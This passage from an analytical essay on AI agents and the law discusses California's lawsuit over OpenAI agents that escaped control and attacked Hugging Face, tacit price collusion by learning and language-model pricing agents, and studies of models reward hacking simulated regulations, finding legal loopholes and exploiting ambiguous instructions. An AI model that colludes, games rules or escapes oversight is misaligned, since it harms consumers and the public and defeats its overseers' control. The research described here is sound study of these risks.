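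A defender of the compliance view could argue that this rule was left out deliberately. In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required wider incident reporting, annual audits and a kill switch, and the governor vetoed it. A company that reports only what SB 53 requires is arguably respecting a public decision. But the governor was deciding on a whole package, two years before these attacks, and MIT Technology Review attributes the narrower law to intense industry lobbying. The veto is hard to read as a considered judgement that companies may keep quiet when their agents break into somebody's computers.

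A threshold of 50 casualties also means that the rule requires a report only after serious harm has occurred. The rule does not cover near misses, which are often the most useful events to report. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason.

### California's lawsuit

California did have general laws it could try. On 16 November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice, which Bonta heads, in effect accuses OpenAI of imposing an externality, objecting that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's experiments.

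Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, also reports his claim that the company deliberately omits or removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 incidents. He has not yet proved any of this in court. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

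The attack took two and a half days. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI ten weeks after the company announced the attack, and sued 118 days after the announcement. This is fast for a lawsuit of this kind, but a final judgment could still take years. Part of the delay comes from a lack of information, as Stone would have predicted. Smalley reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. State officials were also relying on consumer protection laws, which legislators wrote to catch companies that cheat their customers, not ones that lose control of their software.

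The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each user who had relied on a misleading promise about safety, and there were a million such users, the penalty for one defendant alone would be $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he is asking for a court order requiring it to change its practices. That order may matter more to third parties than the money, since it would govern future tests.

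### How speed multiplies the cost of delay

A delay of a year or two may be tolerable when people cause the harm, because people work slowly. Suppose a newly invented practice does one dollar of harm each time someone uses it, and the law takes 730 days to stop it. The total harm is

harm per act × number of actors × acts per actor per day × days of delay.

A firm with 50 employees, each performing the act 20 times a day, does $1,000 of harm a day and $730,000 over the two years. A firm with 10,000 agents, each performing it 1,000 times a day, does $10 million of harm a day and $7.3 billion in total. To keep the agents' harm down to $730,000, a legislature would have to stop them after about an hour and three-quarters, which is faster than any legislature can work.

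The figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out some things that favour the law. Many practices run out of victims or opportunities long before the ten-millionth act of the day. Harm on this scale also attracts attention sooner, but that helps much less than one might hope, because lawmakers still need time to respond. Suppose lawmakers notice a practice once it has done $10 million of harm, then need another 180 days to act. The employees would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to do that much harm, and the agents would do it on the first day. During the next 180 days, the employees would do a further $180,000 of harm and the agents $1.8 billion.

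The formula also leaves out how quickly software can be corrected. A developer can change every copy of an agent overnight, whereas retraining 50 employees might take weeks. The developer could therefore stop the practice on the day it learned of the harm, long before lawmakers could. On the compliance view, though, neither the developer nor the agent would owe it to the victims to stop during the 730 days when the practice remained legal.

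### Liability that works before anyone sues

The best reply is that the calculation leaves out the law that restrains the firm before a specific rule exists. Much of the law consists of general standards that apply to new conduct from the start. The most important is the duty of reasonable care in negligence law.

In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges to New York ran into a gale, and the barges sank. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews did not receive the storm warnings. No statute required a radio, and most tug owners did not supply one, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a US federal appeals court held the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The decision came four years after the sinking, but it applied to what the owners had done in 1928, and a prudent owner could have anticipated it. The case also suggests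 how a court might respond to OpenAI's point that every major lab faces the same challenge.

Liability can therefore deter in advance, provided that

probability of having to pay × damages > gain from the harmful act.

Suppose the firm with 10,000 agents gains 40 cents from each act and expects to pay for 60 percent of the harm, or 60 cents. A sensible firm would never start, because each act would lose money. Acting faster makes no difference, since gains and expected damages both grow in proportion to the number of acts. Over two years, the firm would gain $2.92 billion and expect to pay $4.38 billion.

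Lawyers are already applying general standards to AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told MIT Technology Review that there were plausible grounds for a negligence claim over the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI should have used a stronger sandbox and done more monitoring. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the grounds, all of which long predate chatbots. Intent is also less of a problem in civil cases, because a negligence claim doesn't require proof that anyone meant to cause harm. A California law, AB 316, rules out the defence that the AI acted on its own, according to Mills, but a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

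If obeying the law includes taking reasonable care, as this reply holds, an agent can't treat the absence of a specific prohibition as permission, and the compliance view protects outsiders much better. The view also loses some of the law's predictability, because nobody can look up what a court will one day consider reasonable for a purchasing agent. The agent has to weigh the risk to strangers against the burden of avoiding it, which is close to the moral judgement that the compliance view was supposed to make unnecessary.

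### Where liability fails to deter

Deterrence weakens if the firm can't pay. Suppose the firm in the example has $1 billion in assets and pays out its profits to its owners as it earns them. However much harm it does, it can't lose more than $1 billion, so a 60 percent chance of liability has an expected cost of at most $600 million. The owners would gain $2.92 billion over the two years, so the practice becomes worthwhile again. Fast agents can do more damage than their principal could ever pay for. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could estimate the risk of an unfamiliar practice well enough to price it.

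Harm may also be spread thinly. Someone who loses a dollar will not hire a lawyer and may never notice the loss. A class action, one lawsuit on behalf of many victims, can solve part of this problem, but only if someone detects the pattern and the losses are similar enough for a court to treat together. If victims recover only 30 percent of the harm, the expected damages in the example fall to 30 cents an act, less than the 40 cents the firm gains. Even a victim with a large loss may decide not to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack a crime, but the company, citing a lack of resources, chose not to take OpenAI to court and asked it for $100 million worth of computing power instead.

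The victim must also prove who caused the harm. Suppose 10 people in 10,000 ordinarily develop a certain lung disease, and fumes from a plant raise the number to 15. The plant has caused five cases, but nobody can tell which five. For any one patient, the chance that the plant was responsible is one in three. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that something is more likely than not, so all 15 could lose, and the plant would pay nothing. Many agents working for different principals create a similar problem when they act in the same market or on the same network. Good records of what each agent did would make some of these claims easier to prove, but the principal or developer usually holds them.

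Legislators can fix some of this. Law360 reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a member of the House of Representatives has circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. But such fixes also take time. On 2 December, Rossini (2026) wrote in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remained, especially for the developers of AI models.

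An agent that sincerely follows the law takes reasonable care even when its principal is insolvent and the victims will never find out. A defender of the compliance view can therefore say that these failures matter only when a firm obeys out of fear. But a firm that expects never to face a claim has little financial reason to pay for building such an agent.

Even a sincere agent would do some harm that no general standard covers. The agent that takes all the driving-test slots makes other people wait, and some of them lose a job offer that required a licence. Because these losses are purely economic, with no injury or property damage, the victims probably have no claim in negligence, even if the firm is solvent and keeps good records. The agent would be within the law until somebody wrote a rule about test bookings.

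## A test case: prices that rise without an agreement

The rule about test bookings was missing because nobody had thought to write it. But in competition law, judges and legislators have long known that rivals can keep prices high without an agreement, and have mostly left this legal. The petrol stations' pricing agents in case B kept prices high in this way.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel prices, Judge McKee explained that a Section 1 claim needs an agreement, and that parallel prices alone do not prove one. The claimant must also show evidence such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. European Union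 law also covers "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination, but the EU's Court of Justice has long allowed firms to adapt intelligently to what their rivals do and are likely to do.

One reason for drawing the line there is that a ban on high prices would be hard to obey. A station owner can't ignore the station across the road, and a judge who ordered the owner to do so would end up setting petrol prices. The other reason is that people used to find silent coordination difficult. They had to rely on what the US Supreme Court called "uncertain and ambiguous signals" and were slow to notice when somebody cheated. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) quotes a review of early laboratory experiments, in which people often coordinated with two sellers, rarely with three, and almost never with four or more. Later experiments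 gave less clear-cut results.

### How a threat keeps prices high

Suppose a town has two petrol stations, each paying $1.00 a litre for its fuel. Each sells 6,000 litres a day, minus 500 for every cent of its own margin, plus 400 for every cent of its rival's margin.

| A's price | B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | $1.10 | $500 | $500 |
| $1.30 | $1.30 | $900 | $900 |
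| $1.25 | $1.30 | $1,375 | $300 |
| $1.25 | $1.25 | $875 | $875 |

The competitive price is $1.10, because neither station can gain from there by changing its price alone. A station that moved its price 5 cents in either direction would reduce its profit to $375. The joint-profit price, which a single owner of both stations would charge, is $1.30.

When both charge $1.30, station A can make an extra $475 in a day by cutting its price to $1.25. But suppose B responds with a price war, in which both stations charge $1.10 and each earns $400 a day less than before. After one day of war A is $75 ahead, but after two days it is $325 behind. If A expects the war to last at least two days, it won't cut its price, so the war never happens. Economists call this tacit collusion.

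The arrangement works better when sellers react quickly. If B checks A's price only once a week, A gains $3,325 before B responds, and B would need to keep up the price war for nine days to make the cut unprofitable. If B's agent matches the cut within minutes, B doesn't need a price war, because A gains almost nothing and both stations then earn $875 instead of $900.

Raising the price from $1.10 to $1.30 a litre earns the two stations an extra $800 a day between them. It costs drivers about $1,600 a day, of which $1,200 is the extra they pay for the 6,000 litres they still buy, and the rest is the value they lose by buying 4,000 fewer litres.

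### Learning algorithms and German petrol stations

Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that software could learn this strategy by itself. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices both sellers charged last time, and corrects its estimates by trial and error. The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate. Across 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, pairs of programs typically gained 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought.

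To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so they could not punish a price cut, prices fell close to the competitive level. With three sellers, the programs still captured 64 percent of the possible gain, and with four they captured 56 percent.

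These programs learned far too slowly to worry a competition authority. At typical settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle down, or 97 years if a station changed its price every hour, although their prices began to rise much earlier.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Stations that choose to adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so they relied on adoption decisions at brand headquarters, which a single station does not control.

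In a 2020 working paper on the same data, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adoption raised margins by 9 percent, but only where a station had local competition. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did. If the software had only helped stations to forecast demand, a single adopter should have benefited too. The pattern suggests weaker competition, though it doesn't show that the software punished price cuts, since nobody examined the software itself. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28 percent rise is about 2 cents, which is much less than a 28 percent rise in price.

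### Pricing agents built on language models

Agents built on large language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or retaliation, and the agents could not message each other. Prices consistently settled above the competitive level.

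Small changes in wording made a large difference. When the instructions repeated that profit was what mattered, the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. When the instructions instead pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

The agents sometimes wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether these statements affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. In February 2026 they ran the more collusive instructions again with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and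 a joint-profit price of 1.92.

More recent experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents raised prices by 22 percent and three raised them by 36 percent, but four raised them by only 11 percent and five by only 3 percent. Coordination collapsed when a language-model agent faced a Q-learning program. The risk is therefore greater in a town with two stations that use the same model than in a city with twenty stations and a mix of software.

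It is also unclear how much of the overcharging is collusion in the economist's sense. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that a high price does not show that anyone would punish a price cut, because the agents may have misread their market. A small pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) gives this explanation some support. Pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents reached collusive prices in three of five simulated markets, and in the other two they charged more than a monopolist would, which reduces their own profits. In the three collusive markets, the agents kept prices in the collusive range in all 30 following rounds. When the researchers replaced one agent with a fresh copy, prices were in that range in only 9 of 30 rounds, but customers did not benefit because the new agents started with prices above the monopoly level.

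Principals can make matters worse without meaning to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised the agents' instructions to increase profit. Tacit collusion became more stable, and the agents carried it into markets they had not seen. A shopkeeper who tunes an agent this way might see only that profits have improved.

Agents that can talk to each other sometimes go further and agree to collude. In one experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), simulated sellers with a communication channel and no instruction to cooperate agreed from the outset to fix prices. Fish and colleagues also mention a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run simulated vending businesses. Those models also colluded by communicating with each other.

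### What the law now reaches

If people did what the sellers with a communication channel did, they would be price-fixing, which is punishable in the United States by up to ten years in prison. An agent that follows the as-if-human standard should therefore refuse to join such an agreement. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment made no such agreement. Two shopkeepers who watched each other's windows and never spoke could set prices the same way without breaking the law.

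Recent court cases mostly concern conduct between these two, in which competitors get price recommendations from the same software. In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, hotel guests allege that casino hotels in Atlantic City gave confidential data on prices and occupancy to a program called Rainmaker, which used the combined data to recommend a rate to each hotel. The hotels allegedly accepted its recommendations 90 percent of the time. In 2022 they allegedly rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them.

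A trial court dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit revived it in July 2026. McKee quoted a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. She asked whether it would be okay for "a guy named Bob" to collect every competitor's confidential pricing strategy and then tell them all what to charge. If it isn't okay for Bob, it probably isn't okay for an algorithm either, which is the as-if-human standard in everyday language. The court found only that the guests' claims are plausible enough to proceed, not that the hotels conspired.

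Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) contrasts this with a ruling less than a year earlier, in which another federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says courts now tend to let such claims proceed if competitors allegedly pooled confidential information, and to dismiss them otherwise.

Enforcers have concentrated on pooled data too. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has proposed a settlement with another large landlord in its case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software. In May, Daniel Glad, a senior official in the department's antitrust division, said that "the model did it" is no answer to an antitrust question. In September, he told companies to find out what data goes into their pricing tools and whether it includes competitors'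 confidential information.

Some legislators have gone beyond existing antitrust law. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates them, and California banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or to coerce others into adopting its prices. Terziev and Gulker (2026) complain in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* that these laws are fragmented and vague, leaving companies unsure what they may do.

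None of this clearly covers case B. Each station has its own agent, which reads prices that competitors display to every passing driver. The agents share no confidential data and have made no agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee, but an employee is allowed to read the prices a competitor posts.

### Whether the agent should hold back

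On the compliance view, the pricing agents in case B have obeyed the law and so owe drivers nothing more. A defender of this view will say that if drivers deserve better, legislators should change the law.

This reply is more persuasive here than it was for the factory that split itself in two to avoid a filter rule. High prices differ from fumes because it isn't obvious that anyone has a right to buy petrol at $1.10, and American law would generally let the only station in a town charge $1.30. Courts also considered this kind of pricing and chose to allow it, whereas the people who wrote the filter rule may not have imagined the split. An agent that overrode the courts' decision would be making competition policy, and it might do so badly, since it can't see its rivals' costs and may not know what the competitive price is.

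But courts and legislators tolerated silent coordination partly because people were bad at it. If two agents can achieve it in a few hundred rounds, that tolerance is little evidence of what lawmakers would think of software that does it easily. Laws also change slowly, and drivers would keep losing $1,600 a day while they waited for the legislature to act.

A new law would also be hard to draft. Punishing a rival's price cut can look the same from outside as competing with it, because a seller does both by cutting its own price. A statute that banned retaliation too broadly might make sellers afraid to lower prices at all.

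The agent may be able to avoid this difficulty by declining to punish price cuts, without waiting for anyone to define the offence. It would still need to respond to them, because if B stayed at $1.30 while A charged $1.25, B would earn only $300 a day and A would face little competition. The agent could do so by choosing whichever price earns most at its rivals' current prices, without trying to influence what they charge next. Two such agents starting at $1.30 would both drop to $1.18, then to about $1.13 and $1.11, and soon almost to $1.10. This duty would still allow case A, in which the wholesaler's agent lowered prices to win customers.

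Restraint by a single agent could do some good. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given the more competitive instructions with one given the more collusive instructions, the collusive agent set lower prices than it did against an agent with the same instructions as its own. The competitive agent also earned more than its rival, so a principal who uses such an agent will not necessarily earn less than competitors. Both agents still charged more than the competitive price.

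An instruction may not be enough to make an agent behave this way. Telling GPT-4 that lower prices sell more still left its average price at about 1.69, well above 1.47, and adding that earlier profits were preferable to later ones made almost no difference. If an agent overcharges because it misreads the market, telling it not to punish price cuts won't help. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. A developer would have to test its agents against each other in simulated markets and correct them when prices stayed high.

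Developers are much better placed to do this than the merchants who use the agents. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, its answer was no. A merchant could get the same answer, believe it, and overcharge customers in good faith.

Station owners might not want the corrected agent. Those who could have kept the price at $1.30 would lose up to $400 a day, and many would buy a rival developer's product instead. That is a good reason for a law that binds every developer, but it does not show that the agents owe drivers nothing until a legislature passes one.

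## Loopholes found cheaply and in large numbers

If a legislature banned pricing agents from punishing price cuts, station owners would have a reason to look for a similar practice that the ban did not cover. Any rule that costs people money gives them a reason to look for gaps. That search used to require an expensive lawyer, but an AI agent may be able to do it for a few dollars. If "the law" means the letter of the law, the compliance view implies that an agent that finds and uses a gap has wronged nobody.

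### Evasion, avoidance and intended exceptions

In case C, the filter rule applied above 100 tonnes a year, and the plant emitted 120. A manager who alters the meter readings to show 95 is breaking the rule, and lawyers call this evasion. A manager who cuts emissions to 95 by switching to a cleaner fuel also escapes the filter, but regulators set the threshold partly to encourage this. The agent split the site into two companies, which is avoidance because it satisfied the rule's wording without cutting emissions.

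A useful test is whether the people who made the rule would object to the plan. Legislators who exempt pension contributions from tax want people to save for retirement, so saving to get the exemption isn't cheating. But it can be hard to say what lawmakers would have thought, and courts may disagree about whether a scheme even satisfies the wording. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct near the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The paper applies it to conduct that complies with the letter of a law, runs against its intent and benefits the actor more than ordinary compliance would.

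Japan, for example, killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules. Few people would think that the exemption's drafters had this in mind. A less clear example arose when the European Union began to regulate genetically modified crops, and seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create unregulated crops with similar qualities. This defeated the purpose of the rules if legislators were worried about the crops, but not if they were worried about gene-splicing itself.

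### Why many loopholes go unused

Kane compares financial firms to children who obey the letter of their parents' rules while abusing the spirit. He explains firms' mix of compliance, avoidance and evasion by what each costs them. The law professor Victor Fleischer developed the point about avoidance in a 2010 article. Its abstract, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), defines regulatory arbitrage as restructuring a deal to reduce regulatory costs without unduly altering its underlying economics.

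*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) gives Fleischer's example of a company that incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, although it would be cheapest to govern in Delaware. The move makes sense only if the tax saving exceeds the extra cost of being in Bermuda. Fleischer lists transaction costs of this kind as one of five constraints on regulatory arbitrage. The others are anti-avoidance laws, lawyers' concern for their professional reputations, ethics, and the political risk of annoying officials whose approval a company may need later. He expected little from professional and ethical scruples, and wrote that asking about them "almost seems quaint".

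If scruples are weak, the cost of finding a loophole is much of what keeps firms from using it. Suppose a badly drafted tax credit lets each of 100,000 small firms save $5,000 a year in a way nobody intended. A specialist charges $20,000 to find the gap and adapt it to one firm's accounts. A firm that hired the specialist for a single year's saving would lose $15,000, so the gap stays unused and the public loses nothing. If an agent can do the same work for $50, every firm gains $4,950, and the public loses $500 million a year under the same statute.

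Some firms could already afford the specialist. A company that could save $1 million through the same gap would have used it years ago, which is why Fleischer thought the rich and well-advised avoid burdens that other people bear. Cheap advice would remove that advantage, and a small firm could reasonably ask why only its larger competitors should benefit from bad drafting. But equal access doesn't restore the lost revenue. The government must still find $500 million by raising other taxes or cutting services, and many of the people who pay won't own a business that could use the gap.

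Specialists could also have divided their fee among many clients, as promoters of tax shelters have done. But promoters have to advertise, and an advertisement can alert the tax authority. If 100,000 agents each found the same gap while preparing their own principal's return, there would be no promoter to investigate. Pollman adds the loss of public goodwill to Fleischer's list. A company that openly exploits gaps can lose that goodwill, as Uber did before London's transport authority refused to renew its licence in 2017. Pollman notes that this threat restrains a company only if the public can see what it is doing. A bakery that exploits a gap in its tax return is therefore unlikely to face a boycott.

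Heavy fines can make lawful ways around a rule more attractive. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. A firm might try to avoid both by adding an employee who approves the system's recommendations, then arguing that the system is not autonomous enough to count as AI under the Act. People tend to rely too heavily on such recommendations, so the employee might do little to reduce the risk.

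### Tax schemes and the price of advice

The invented prices in the tax-credit example are close to real ones. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) assembled 36 known American tax schemes, most from a public register kept by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Each scheme took at least nine hours to reconstruct and check, and many tax lawyers with the expertise needed charge over $1,000 an hour. At that rate the labour would cost more than $9,000 a scheme, even though the IRS or a court had already described the basic idea.

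By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, reported in July that Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model it had run on a set of professional legal tasks, cost about $18.90 a task. The model met 93.6 percent of the criteria but fully completed only 14.2 percent of the tasks, so a firm would be unwise to rely on its advice without checking it. In the tax-credit example, though, a firm could pay a lawyer $1,000 for an hour's review and still be $3,950 better off.

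Blair-Stanek and colleagues found the models of 2025 generally mediocre at tax planning, with "occasional flashes of brilliance". One of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, produced a working scheme that appears to be new. The models were much worse at noticing when a scheme would fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme clearly could not work, and three reasoning models still judged between 12 and 20 of them potentially viable. A small business that trusted such a model might file an unlawful return, believing it had found a loophole.

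American tax law makes the line between avoiding tax and breaking the law harder to draw. A taxpayer who discloses a scheme can avoid penalties if there is a "reasonable basis" for it, even if the scheme would fail in court. Blair-Stanek and colleagues say that many schemes meet this standard but are legally incorrect, and that taxpayers who use them hope to escape an audit. An agent that discloses such a scheme on its principal's tax return can protect the principal from penalties, but it has not obeyed the law if the law means what a court would decide.

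### Training a model inside simulated rules

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, investigated whether a model would learn to use loopholes without being asked. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and a program adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Models trained this way often raise their score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Liu and colleagues reasoned that regulations resemble scoring systems because both contain thresholds and exceptions that capture only part of what their makers wanted.

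The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reproduced real regulations from before legislators, courts or companies closed loopholes in them. The later corrections served as a hidden answer key. Another 20 contained loopholes that the researchers had planted, and the last 20 moved those planted loopholes into invented worlds.

In each system, the model in training received the rules, its role and the scoring scheme, and wrote a batch of plans. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions and worked out the result from a fixed description of how the simulated institution behaved. The model in training never received that description, so it could improve its score only by writing better plans.

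A plan that broke the current rules scored zero. Any other plan scored 1 point if it beat the best result so far, or half a point if it didn't, plus up to 1 more point for its rank within the batch. Training then made plans like those that scored above average more likely. After each round, the system turned every successful exploit into a patch, a plain-language rule that closed the loophole, and added it to the rules for the next round.

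After ten rounds, the model had rediscovered an average of 61.25 percent of the historical loopholes, and 90.85 percent of its strategies matched a loophole in the answer key. Nobody had instructed it to look for loopholes, but the patches it read from the second round onwards listed exploits that had worked, which was a fairly strong hint to do so.

The comparison with simpler methods is important for interpreting the headline figure. All the methods in the table had the same budget of attempts.

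| Method | Historical loopholes found | Planted loopholes found | Invented-world loopholes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many plans at once, no training or feedback | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with patches, no training | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and altering earlier prompts, no training | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning with patches | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

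Training helped the model find loopholes in the real regulations, but the untrained model found more than half of them just by writing many plans. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the model trained on those worlds, although training on the historical rules improved results on both of the other sets. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model told to maximise a score will use loopholes, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning gives it the ability to find them.

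The usual safeguards did little. The model often refused when the researchers asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when they asked for the highest-scoring plan. When they asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative. Making the penalties in the scoring scheme 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but barely reduced the number found. One would expect this if the plans avoid the penalized conduct.

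### Drug patents, and a hundred rounds of patches

One of the historical systems simulates the Hatch–Waxman Act, a 1984 American law on competition between brand-name drugs and cheaper generic copies. Under the Act, when a brand-name company sues a generic maker for patent infringement, approval of the copy is automatically delayed for 30 months. By listing further patents, companies could obtain several delays in a row, and three would keep a copy off the market for seven and a half years. In 2003, 19 years after passing the Act, Congress limited companies to one delay per generic application.

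The model found this loophole first. It then found that a brand-name company could pay a generic maker to settle the lawsuit and stay out of the market. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such payments could be challenged under antitrust law. Later the model found that the company could extend protection by slightly reformulating a drug, or by moving patients to a new version before a copy of the old one arrived. Members of Congress have introduced bills against such tactics, but Congress had not enacted them as of 2026.

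The model found these loopholes in roughly the order in which American institutions dealt with them, though Liu and colleagues call this a tendency, not a guarantee. The model may have recalled the loopholes rather than discovered them, since lawyers and journalists have written about all these tactics and its training data probably included some of that writing. Recall would be enough to exploit a known loophole, but it would not help with a law Congress had only just passed.

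For the drug-patent rules and four other historical systems, Liu and colleagues continued the training for 100 rounds. The model's list of loopholes kept growing, reaching 64 for drug patents and 65 for airline tickets. In some later plans, the model reused an old exploit and changed the wording to fit the latest patch. A patch might limit how many lawsuits a drug company could file without removing the company's advantage from delay.

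The patches did some good. Scores in most of the five systems peaked early and then declined, and in four of them no plan in the final round passed the checks. A legislature would welcome amendments that made loopholes steadily less profitable, even if people kept finding new ones. But the experiment did not measure whether 58 patches to the drug-patent rules would also have stopped companies from doing useful things.

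Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage. No real court or tax office took part. They trained five small models with freely available weights, including their main model, Qwen3-30B, and none worked as an agent with tools. Companies now sell much stronger models, which may find more loopholes or be better trained not to use them. An AI model also judged whether each strategy matched a known loophole. Its judgments matched the humans' final verdict in 93 of 100 sampled cases, but the two people who first labelled those cases agreed on only 83.

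### Hidden flaws and ambiguous instructions

A flaw in a law can also be useful to someone who wants to disable that law. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) borrows a term from computer security, where a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers have had no time to fix. A legal zero-day is a newly discovered flaw that takes effect without a court case, causes serious disruption, and needs weeks or months to repair. In 2017, for instance, Australians realised that some members of parliament were dual citizens, whom the constitution had barred from serving since 1901. The Deputy Prime Minister had to leave office, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

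Sadler and Sherburn also mention New Zealand's discovery in 2013 that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, which invalidated many appointments. A manufacturer's agent might discover that pollution inspectors had taken the wrong oath and advise its principal to ignore their orders. If the appointments were invalid, the manufacturer might break no law by ignoring the orders, and its neighbours would lose their protection until the legislature corrected the mistake.

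To test whether models could find such flaws, Sadler and Sherburn asked lawyers to make small, plausible changes to existing laws that would stop an important part from working. For example, narrowing a definition might legalize a whole class of harmful conduct. The version of the study that Sadler and Sherburn published in a journal this year used nine puzzles from Australia, Britain, India and Brazil, according to *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026). None of the six models found more than 10 percent of the flaws. Every model failed on the same four puzzles, and detection rates on the other five ranged from 3 to 30 percent.

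The models dated from mid-2025 and had no tools or internet access, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. They also aren't directly comparable with the 61.25 percent in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because the tasks were very different. Sadler and Sherburn accepted only one answer to each puzzle, a flaw that the model had to trace through a statute. Liu and colleagues' model could make many attempts and received credit for any known loophole. A firm looking for a tax saving is in a similar position to Liu and colleagues' model, because it doesn't care which gap it finds.

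An agent may also interpret an ambiguous rule in its principal's favour. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as they could while complying with a user's requests. When the user asked for "some" of them, Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. When asked separately, it always recognised that the user wanted more than one.

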